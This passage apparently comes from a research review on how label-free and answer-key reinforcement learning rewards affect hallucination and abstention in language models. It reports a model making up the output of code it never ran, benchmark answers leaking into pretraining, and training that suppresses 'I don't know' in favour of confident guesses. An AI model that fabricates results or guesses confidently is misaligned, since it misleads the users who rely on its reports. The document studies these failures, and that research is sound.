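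Errors may not cancel as well over many steps as they do within one. The average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and over nine steps the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Collapse in other experiments often took hundreds of steps, so a 20-step result is weak evidence on whether cancellation can prevent it.

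Cancellation also doesn't fully explain what He and colleagues found. When a model trains on only one problem, no other problems can cancel its errors. With 32 problems, all with wrong votes, the formula gives an R of about 0.9 if the lengths are equal and ρ_t is 0.007. The errors would then be nearly as large as the signal, and they would build up as the same 32 problems were repeated. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect majority voting to do worse when training repeats the same problems.

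### Habits, format and leaked answers

A rival explanation is that almost any reward can bring out abilities the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer to each training problem, kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding responses at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer put in a box by 13.8.

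They suggest two reasons why wrong labels helped. Many wrong answers are close to the true one, so the reasoning behind them may be largely correct. Training on a wrong label also rewards the model for finishing its solution and stating its answer in a form that a program can read.

Before training, the model also included Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run any. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under random or wrong rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. But code does not fully explain the improvement, because wrong labels helped just as much on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions that used code.

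This habit can itself involve hallucination. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the model writes a program and then makes up its output. The number is correct, but the program was never run. A test that checks only final answers would show an improvement even if such invented outputs became more common.

Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a useful coding habit, mostly stayed flat or got worse under these spurious rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another reason for the difference. They conclude that the MATH-500 test had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data and that spurious rewards help the model retrieve answers it has memorised. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero.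 When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models, which both He and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues used. Wilson and colleagues checked that MATH-500 barely overlapped with their training problems, but this does not rule out that the model saw MATH-500 during pretraining. The model could therefore have memorised some of the 13 repaired answers.

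Leakage cannot explain every gain, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, replaced the training questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and assigned rewards at random. The best of 32 runs on a partly trained OLMo-2 model raised accuracy on synthetic problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The best run is not typical, and in a related experiment with 16 runs per condition, average gains were at most 14 points. Still, neither the questions nor the rewards contained correct answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

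Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the question as open. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which gives tokens that are already probable more room to increase in probability. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the model often improved without it. They argue that stronger models gain more because random rewards do less damage when most responses are correct.

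### Would wrong votes on facts cancel too?

The experiments above all concern mathematics, so any conclusion about factual questions is an inference. As Mao and colleagues point out, a mathematics problem determines its answer, and a model can get better at working it out. But a model cannot work out the year a bridge opened from the question alone. If it never learned the year, training on questions about other bridges cannot supply it.

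Habits such as recalling related facts before answering might still help when the model knows the year but rarely gives it. But the correct dates of unrelated events have little in common, so the true-answer gradients may point in nearly unrelated directions. If ρ_t and ρ_e are both zero, R does not depend on batch size. With half the votes wrong and gradients of equal length, it stays at 0.71 whether an update covers 32 questions or 10,000. Training on other questions would then do little to correct wrong votes on facts, though those votes might also do little damage to the other questions.

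Training on some factual errors does push a model in the same direction across questions. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worst where misconceptions are widespread. Majority voting is also likely to discourage the model from saying "I don't know". Suppose that on each of 100 questions about obscure birthdays, two of eight rollouts abstain, three give the same false date and three give other false dates. An answer key that rewards only correct dates gives all eight a zero, so it does not change the model. A majority vote rewards the most common date on each question. Those dates differ from question to question, so their effects on other questions may cancel, but abstention is discouraged on all 100, and that effect would add up.

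## On factual questions, does agreement between a model's answers indicate truth?

Agreement is a weaker sign of truth on factual questions than on competition mathematics, because models often give the same false answer every time they are asked. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on majority votes or its own confidence over factual questions and then measured hallucination or abstention. The best available evidence is how often a model repeats the same false answer before such training.

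### Scattered and systematic errors

A majority-vote reward strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often. This removes varied errors when the true answer is the most common one, but entrenches an error when the model repeats the same wrong answer most often. Whether training on agreement reduces false answers depends on how common each kind of error is.

The bound by Wang and colleagues implies that, with enough rollouts, votes are wrong about as often as the model's most probable answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, on reasoning benchmarks, the share of wrong votes rises sharply as problems get harder.

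*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares agreement with correctness on AIME problems and GPQA science questions, using 265,000 samples, 50 per case. In the GPQA results that Ding highlights, self-agreement was high in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The model was therefore in high agreement on a wrong answer in 37% of all cases and on a correct one in 40%, so an agreement reward would strengthen false answers almost as often as true ones. GPQA is multiple choice, and Ding notes that a model can repeat an answer because it favours that option's position in the list, so some of this agreement may have nothing to do with beliefs about science.

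### Confident errors after ordinary post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, and found large increases in confident errors for all five. Of their 22,267 questions, 12,509 came from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and 9,758 came from the trivia collection TriviaQA. Each model answered by always choosing the most likely next token. The last two columns of the table show what share of the answers above their 0.95 threshold were wrong.

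| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Ratio | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share of confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 4% | 23% |

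Tuned models are also confident in many more correct answers, so the ratios alone exaggerate the change for a user. But even among confident answers, the share that were wrong rose three- to tenfold. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

Many of these errors follow recognisable associations. In 44% of the audited cases, the model named a close neighbour of the right answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of a spy novel. In another 32%, it gave a more typical example, such as Saskatoon, Saskatchewan's largest city, instead of Regina as the province's capital. Only 9% were plausible strings with no such link, like an invented founding year.

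How often a model repeats these errors depends on the sampling temperature. The repetition rate of 68.4% is for Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7, and the rate for Qwen3-8B at that temperature was 72.3%. At 1.0, the rates fell to 44.1% and 49.5%, but the correct answer still appeared only 12.4% and 10.8% of the time. Majority-vote training often samples at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so the false answer would win the vote on many of these questions. *HACK* (2025) also found more high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.0.

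### Semantic entropy

Counting exact matches understates agreement, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping samples according to meaning. If M samples fall into groups of size |C₁|, |C₂| and so on, it is

−Σᵢ (|Cᵢ|/M) × log(|Cᵢ|/M).

If five of a model's eight sampled answers date a bridge to 1932, two to 1934 and one to 1931, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all eight give 1932, it is zero, whether or not that year is correct.

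Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, barely better than chance, in instruction-tuned ones. They do not specify which answers these two figures cover. Their detailed results cover only answers above the 0.95 confidence threshold, where agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Low values are unsurprising there, because samples mostly agree when the model is that confident, whether it is right or wrong. If the 0.51 comes from this restricted group and the 0.78 from all answers, the drop is partly an artefact of comparing different sets of answers.

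Among the same confident answers, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. Small differences in probability therefore contain information that a vote discards. Training that rewards low entropy could well erase those differences.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues also tested successive checkpoints of TÜLU 3, an openly documented model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its developers first fine-tuned it on example responses, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer some responses over others, and finally used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

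| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Most of the increase came before reinforcement learning began. The entropy of the first answer token also fell at every stage, from 3.63 to 1.94. Answers stayed at about three tokens, so length cannot explain the trend.

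In a second series, built on Mistral-7B, answer length strongly affected the count of confident errors. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the count fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model had started answering in full sentences, and their optional wording lowered the average token probability. At a threshold of 0.80, confident errors rose after fine-tuning, from 1,341 to 1,473.

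### Limits of the study

None of these models was trained on an intrinsic reward, so the study shows only that ordinary post-training can leave a model with many systematic errors. Later training on agreement would reward those errors as if they were correct.

In a controlled experiment on ordinary post-training, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs with DPO. Confident errors rose only slightly at first, from 1,615 to 1,641 after one pass over the data, but reached 2,409 after eight passes, when accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points. The researchers point out that the DPO objective rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, however large it already is. When they capped the gap, confident errors after eight passes were 35% lower. Self-certainty, like the uncapped gap, has no upper limit.

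The study's figures also conflict. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. LLaMA-3.1-8B gives about a fifth more wrong answers after tuning in the main comparison, but about a fifth fewer in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increase in both tables, so the direction of that change is much better established than its size. It remains unclear whether tuning increased the total number of errors.

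Part of the increase in confident errors comes from the prompt. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's parameters, because tuned models still made more confident errors than base models when asked without the chat format. But in their counts, dropping that format removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. This comparison is also confounded, because the base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw none. The errors still matter in practice because people normally use these models through the chat format.

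Finally, an answer can score 0.95 even when the model gives it a probability below 95%. Once a model has written the first token of a name, the remaining tokens are often almost certain. A four-token name can therefore pass the threshold with a first-token probability of only about 0.81, while a one-token answer needs 0.95.

### When associations override known facts

A model can make a systematic error even when it knows the relevant fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add one fact that rules out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. Separate questions tested whether it knew the deciding fact about each candidate.

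Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, 36% to 80% of errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate fact questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, error rates fell to zero in six of the eight combinations and to at most 3.4% in the other two.

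Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a model of competing associations. Suppose the question asks whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Pretraining text links relativity to Einstein so often that the association may outweigh the word "not". In their model, the odds of the false answer over the true one are at least roughly

The misleading association is compared with the correct one by multiplying two ratios. The first is the frequency of the misleading association divided by the frequency of the correct one. The second is how strongly the misleading association predicts the false answer divided by how strongly the correct association predicts the true one.

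The result assumes that the rest of the question does not change the balance between the two associations, which is a strong assumption when the question contains the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues could not check the frequencies because they had no access to the models' training data. They did rule out a simple preference for famous names. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of questions, but models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest.

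More reasoning reduced errors from 23.9% to 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 37.2% to 10.6% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 improved only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini got slightly worse. Voting among longer chains of reasoning may therefore correct some errors that voting among short answers would reinforce, but not reliably.

Semantic entropy barely helped find these errors. When Hu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.528, compared with 0.987 for a program that checked answers against the scientists' full profiles. The test was not limited to confident answers, so it supports the broader claim that agreement can fail to indicate truth on factual questions. However, the questions were designed as traps with only two options, so the result is weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary use.

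### Consensus thresholds and negative labels

Several methods try to make votes safer by ignoring weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from responses with above-average token entropy. Apart from a small adjustment for entropy, a rewarded answer with half the votes gets 0.5, and a penalised answer with 5% gets 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075.

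The new method improved results most on difficult mathematics. With 32 votes per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% under ordinary majority voting. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4% with the new method and 2.6% with majority voting. Without the negative labels, the new method reached only 1.2% on the smaller model, below the 1.9% it scored before training. On AMC problems, the answers the method penalised were almost always wrong.

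The method also preserved more of the correct answers that the model gives only occasionally. After training on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B solved 60.2% of AMC problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 54.2% after ordinary majority voting. The untrained model solved 67.5%.

Nobody has tested this method on factual recall. On GPQA, its accuracy was within one percentage point of majority voting's. It did worse than majority voting when Qwen2.5-3B trained on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems. According to the paper, the small model lacked the necessary knowledge, so its answers were too scattered to pass the thresholds and it received few positive rewards.

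For factual questions, a larger concern is that strong false majorities easily pass the thresholds. If five of eight rollouts wrongly date the bridge to 1932 and two date it to 1934, the false year has 62.5% of the votes and a lead of 37.5 points, so it earns a reward. The negative labels might make the problem worse by penalising correct answers. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors, the correct answer typically made up less than 12.5% of the samples, which is low enough to be penalised if its token entropy is above average. A rare "I don't know" could be penalised in the same way.

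*RESTRAIN* (2025) gives some weight to every answer, penalises rollouts with low confidence, and gives less weight to questions on which the model's answers disagree. These adjustments still depend on the model's own answers, as Yang and colleagues point out about such safeguards. They therefore offer little protection when the model is consistently wrong.

### Votes from other models

A vote among several models can correct one model's systematic errors if the others do not share them. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different families each answer a question once, then used their majority answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions from one of the four. The table compares this with a vote among the 12 candidates.

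| Test | Vote among one model's answers | Vote across four models | All four models agree on the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The last column sets a limit, because no measure of agreement can detect an error on which every model agrees. In Liu's simplest model, each wrong model has a probability s of giving one shared false answer, and with M models the limit is

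(probability that all M models are wrong) × s^M.

If all four models are wrong on 27% of questions, this gives 11% when s is 0.8 and 0.2% when s is 0.3. Adding models helps a lot when their wrong answers differ, but much less when they tend to give the same one.

Liu attributes the high figure on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, which makes wrong answers match by chance. But if four models each chose at random among nine wrong options, they would all match only once in 729 tries. Most of the 14.3% must come from shared mistakes, whether in the models, the answer key or the program that reads the answers.

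Other comparisons suggest that models share many false beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM collection of benchmarks and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, and models from the same company did so about two percentage points more often. Ding found that confident errors recurred across different companies' models more often than would be expected by chance.

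Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this agreement. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, whereas a question about a birthday has hundreds of possible wrong answers. Models may therefore agree less often on obscure dates than these figures suggest. They are more likely to share an error like naming Saskatoon instead of Regina as Saskatchewan's capital, because the association behind it probably appears in all their training data.

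### Another model's probabilities as a reward

Liu used other models only to select answers. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses another model for training. The reward is the log-probability that this fixed model, called the verifier, gives to each token of the response. This doesn't require counting final answers, so it also works for open-ended writing.

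They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions, mostly with a verifier from a different model family. Two language models then compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting version, and preferred the trained model's responses 52.5% to 71.4% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained model won 70.0% of comparisons with the best verifier from another family, 63.0% with a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B as the verifier, and 55.8% with a randomly initialised verifier. In a related comparison, a model rewarded for its own low token entropy won 58.0%.

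Gorbett and Shirazi did not measure hallucination, and they acknowledge that their reward favours responses to which the verifier assigns high probability, even if they are incorrect. For example, if the verifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to 1932 and 0.1 to the true year, 1934, the rewards are −0.51 and −2.30 respectively, using natural logarithms. Training would therefore push a model towards 1932 even if it started with the correct year. "I don't know" receives a high reward only if the verifier also assigns it a high probability as a response to the question.

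### Using disagreement to teach abstention

The nearest existing experiments on factual questions use agreement to decide whether the model should answer at all. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) describes a method that samples several answers to each training question and calculates their semantic entropy. According to *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), the method then trains the model on its own usual answer when entropy is low and trains it to abstain when entropy is high. The 2025 paper extends the idea to reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the model's confidence in each group of answers with the same meaning.

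The 2024 method matched or outperformed methods that needed correct answers, on a measure that combines accuracy with how often the model answers. This is encouraging for errors that vary between samples. If a model gives a different birthday in every sample, the method would train it to say that it does not know, whereas majority voting would train it to give one of those dates. But if the model gives the same false birthday every time, semantic entropy is zero, and both methods would train it to give that date.

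## Do rewards checked against known answers avoid the problem?

Rewards checked against known answers only partly avoid the problem. They do not reward false answers, but they do not score the reasoning before the answer, and they usually give abstention the same score as an error. Models trained this way on factual questions have become more likely to repeat false statements from their own reasoning, and several have almost stopped saying "I don't know".

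### Correct answers with false reasoning

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a correct answer makes all of the reasoning before it more probable, including any false statements the model later drops. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, by Anirudh Atmakuru and Tanya Goyal, gives the example of a question whose answer is Mount Everest. The model's reasoning states that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then drops both claims and reaches the right answer.

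Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether such statements stay in the model by training six open models with GRPO and an answer key: four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and OLMoE-1B-7B. They trained each model on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA, whose facts it had probably seen in pretraining, and separately on 3,609 questions from QuALITY about 265 books and articles. For QuALITY, they first gave the models extra pretraining on those texts, then asked the questions without showing the texts.

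For each training question with both right and wrong rollouts, the researchers picked one correct rollout at random. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement from the rollout's reasoning, checking it against the original text for QuALITY and against web pages for TriviaQA. One author checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements by hand and found that 98% were false. GPT-4.1-mini then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is, whose options were the model's false claim and three plausible alternatives.

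The memorisation score of a false statement is

m = (share of later checkpoints that pick it) − (1 if the last checkpoint before the model wrote it already picked it, otherwise 0).

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model. There were eight, saved at equal intervals during one pass over the data, plus the starting model. If the checkpoint before the statement did not pick it and four of the five checkpoints after the statement did, the score is 0.8.

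Training could make a model more settled in all its beliefs, which would raise the score even for statements that never earned a reward. To control for this, the researchers collected false statements in the same way from 1,000 questions the models never trained on. The table gives averages over the six models.

| False statements | Picked before | Picked after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, rewarded | 73.5% | 79.2% | +5.7 points |
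| QuALITY, control | 79.8% | 80.2% | +0.5 points |
| TriviaQA, rewarded | 40.4% | 44.4% | +4.0 points |
| TriviaQA, control | 42.1% | 42.0% | −0.1 points |

Across both datasets, the rise was 4.83 points for rewarded statements and 0.17 for the control. Every model showed this difference on each dataset. On QuALITY, the rewarded statements started about six points below the control and ended at roughly the same level, so their lower starting point may explain some of the difference there. The TriviaQA sets started within two points of each other, and the results still differed by about four points.

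A second control used false statements from rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. The update makes such rollouts less probable. The statements' average score was −0.2 on QuALITY and −2.0 on TriviaQA. Writing a false statement during training therefore entrenched it in the model only when a correct answer followed.

An effect of four or five points is modest for any single statement, but there are many statements. In correct rollouts, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained something false, depending on the model and dataset. Over two passes through the data, accuracy on new questions rose by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see only improvement.

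### Retractions, hard questions and abstention

Retracting a false statement made little difference to its score. On TriviaQA, the scores for statements that the model later retracted and those it left standing differed by 0.08 points on average, and by at most 0.18 for any model. The labels separating the two groups were about 90% accurate, so labeling errors could have hidden a small difference but probably not a large one. The result makes sense because the update gives a retraction the same advantage as the statement it retracts.

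Memorisation was strongest on the hardest training questions, those with the fewest correct rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's scaling causes this. A correct rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but 0.38 if seven are correct, so a false statement in the single correct rollout is reinforced about seven times as strongly. Rare successes are valuable in mathematics because they may contain a method the model seldom finds, whereas a rare success at recalling a name contains no such method and may be partly luck.

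However, the scaling cannot fully explain memorisation, because the average score was almost the same with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that estimates advantages without comparing rollouts in a group.

To test abstention, the researchers replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above". Models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often on average after the false statement had earned a reward. In the control set, the change averaged 0.07 points and had no consistent direction. For statements from rollouts with wrong answers, models chose "None of the above" about 8 points more often. Choosing that option is not quite the same as saying "I don't know", but each change matches the direction of the reward.

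After a second pass over the training questions, models still picked the memorised statements about as often as they had just after first writing them. A KL penalty did little to help, lowering the average score on QuALITY from 5.66 to 5.14. Its coefficient was only 0.001, so this is weak evidence about what a much stronger penalty would do.

### Limits of the multiple-choice test

A model that picks a false statement from a list may never write it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this and rely on the change in the score rather than its level. Shuffling the options moved the scores by only 0.13 points on average.

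A more serious limit is that most of the questions had no true option. The truth appeared among the alternatives in 39 of 200 questions sampled from TriviaQA, and in none of a similar sample from QuALITY. When no option is true, a higher score shows only that the model prefers one falsehood to others. On the 39 questions with a true option, models chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while their choices of their own false statement rose from 8 to 14.

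The researchers also measured the probability of each false statement given the original question, which is closer to ordinary writing. This probability rose sharply at the next checkpoint for rewarded statements and stayed high, but did not rise comparably in the control. Neither measure shows how often a trained model states the falsehood to a user on its own.

### Checking the facts in the reasoning

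Atmakuru and Goyal see two difficulties with the obvious remedy of rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. Checking every statement in long reasoning takes a lot of work. It is also unclear how to score a false statement that the model later retracts, because penalising it might discourage the exploration that helps with mathematics.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried a version of this. They split each rollout's reasoning into single facts and had GPT-4o-mini check each one against an external knowledge base. The reward had three parts:

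- 1 point for the required format, and −1 otherwise;
- 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer;
- the share of facts in the reasoning that the knowledge base supported.

They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations, and tested it on 300 questions each from SimpleQA and a Chinese counterpart.

| Reward | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, abstained | Chinese SimpleQA, wrong |
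|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% |
| All three, but −1 for abstaining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% |

Checking facts did not reduce wrong answers unless abstention also earned a reward. Adding the fact check to the answer reward lowered errors by 3 points on SimpleQA, which is within the noise for 300 questions, and raised them by 17 points on the Chinese test. The model was right on fewer than 2% of the SimpleQA questions before and after the full training, so nearly all the improvement came from answering less often. Ren and colleagues did not test whether their method stops a model from memorising its own false statements.

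When the reward deducted a point for abstaining, the model at first abstained more, presumably because wrong answers also lost a point. Later it went back to guessing, and its errors rose again.

### The loss of "I don't know"

An ordinary outcome reward gives abstention 0, so abstention gets a negative advantage whenever at least one rollout in the group is correct. If none is correct, all advantages are zero. The reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely.

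In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, many of which they had made by removing a condition from a real problem.

In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers start at 1. Without that condition, the answer could be 7 (from the numbers 1 to 69) or 37 (from 27 to 44), among others. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, but nothing in the question supported its assumption.

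Training cut the rate of abstention on unanswerable problems by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, the four models abstained on between 0% and 2% of the 246 unanswerable problems that people had verified. Three of the four also abstained on fewer than 10% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention only on those. Abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 2% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 75% for Llama, but only from 0% to 1% for the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On unanswerable factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate rose from 9% to 99%.

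This lowered the three Qwen models' scores on the AMC competition by 7 to 10 percentage points, though their MATH-500 scores did not change. The tests included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to almost any factual question would also have scored 99%.

### Making errors cost more than abstention

Another approach is to change the reward rather than mix in unanswerable problems. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

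Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a question about the year a bridge opened. One has the correct answer, 1934, two have "I don't know" and five have 1932. The table shows each rollout's advantage under three rewards.

| Rollout | Answer key, 1 or 0 | Answer key, 1, 0 or −1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 (true) | +2.65 | +2.12 | −1.29 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 | −1.29 |
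| 1932 (false) | −0.38 | −0.71 | +0.77 |

The model becomes less likely to abstain when trained with the ordinary answer key, even though most of its answers are wrong. It becomes more likely to abstain when trained with the three-way reward, which matches the guessing calculation for a 1-point penalty.

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they also trained the models with a two-way reward that treats abstention as an error. The figures below are averages over the four sets when the models had no retrieved documents.

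| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is the clearest evidence that training on correct answers can increase hallucination. The two-way reward made both models more accurate, but it also raised their rate of wrong answers by about ten percentage points, because they guessed on questions where they had previously abstained. With retrieved documents in the prompt, the same reward reduced Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7% but raised Qwen's from 46.5% to 50.1%.

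The three-way reward cut wrong answers by well over half but lowered accuracy without documents by 1 to 4 points. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

The best reward for abstention depends on how much the user values an abstention. When abstaining earned 0, Llama with documents answered 19.4% of CRAG questions wrongly and abstained on 24.0%. When abstaining earned half a point, it answered 15.8% wrongly and abstained on 33.7%. Wei and colleagues prefer the first setting, which scores higher on right minus wrong answers (37.2 against 34.7). If each abstention also adds half a point to the final score, the second setting scores higher, at about 51.6 against 49.2.

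### Penalising confident errors

The three-way reward treats all wrong answers alike, whether the model was hesitant or nearly certain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, made the penalty depend on confidence c, the average probability of the answer's tokens:

r = 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)² for a correct answer,

r = −1 − 0.5 × c² for a wrong answer.

A wrong answer earns −1.45 at a confidence of 0.95 and −1.05 at 0.30. The answer key determines whether confidence raises or lowers the reward, unlike in an intrinsic reward for confidence.

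The reward for abstaining also varies by question. The training program uses the rollouts that answered the question to estimate q, the probability that the model's accuracy on it is below one half. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (2q − 1). If all accuracies are assumed equally likely at the start, abstaining earns +0.44 when one answer is right and five are wrong (q = 0.94), and −0.44 when five are right and one is wrong.

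The comparison below averages three sets of factual questions. All models had the same five retrieved passages for each question.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, right | Llama-3-8B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.9% | 30.7% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 53.8% | 46.1% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 22.9% |
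| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

In these figures, as before, the ordinary outcome reward increased both right and wrong answers. CalibraRL had the fewest wrong answers. On Llama, it had fewer wrong answers than TruthRL but also fewer right ones, by about the same number, so right minus wrong was practically equal. It improved on TruthRL in both counts only on Qwen.

After training, expected calibration error was 30.8% lower on average across the two models and three datasets. This before-and-after comparison does not isolate the effect of the confidence penalty. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty, the share of wrong answers rose by only about 1 percentage point.

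The method's formula also has a side effect. If all eight rollouts are wrong but differ in confidence, GRPO gives the less confident ones a positive advantage, which could make the model more likely to give a false answer, though a hesitant one. The abstention reward can offset this only if at least one rollout abstains.

### Fake citations

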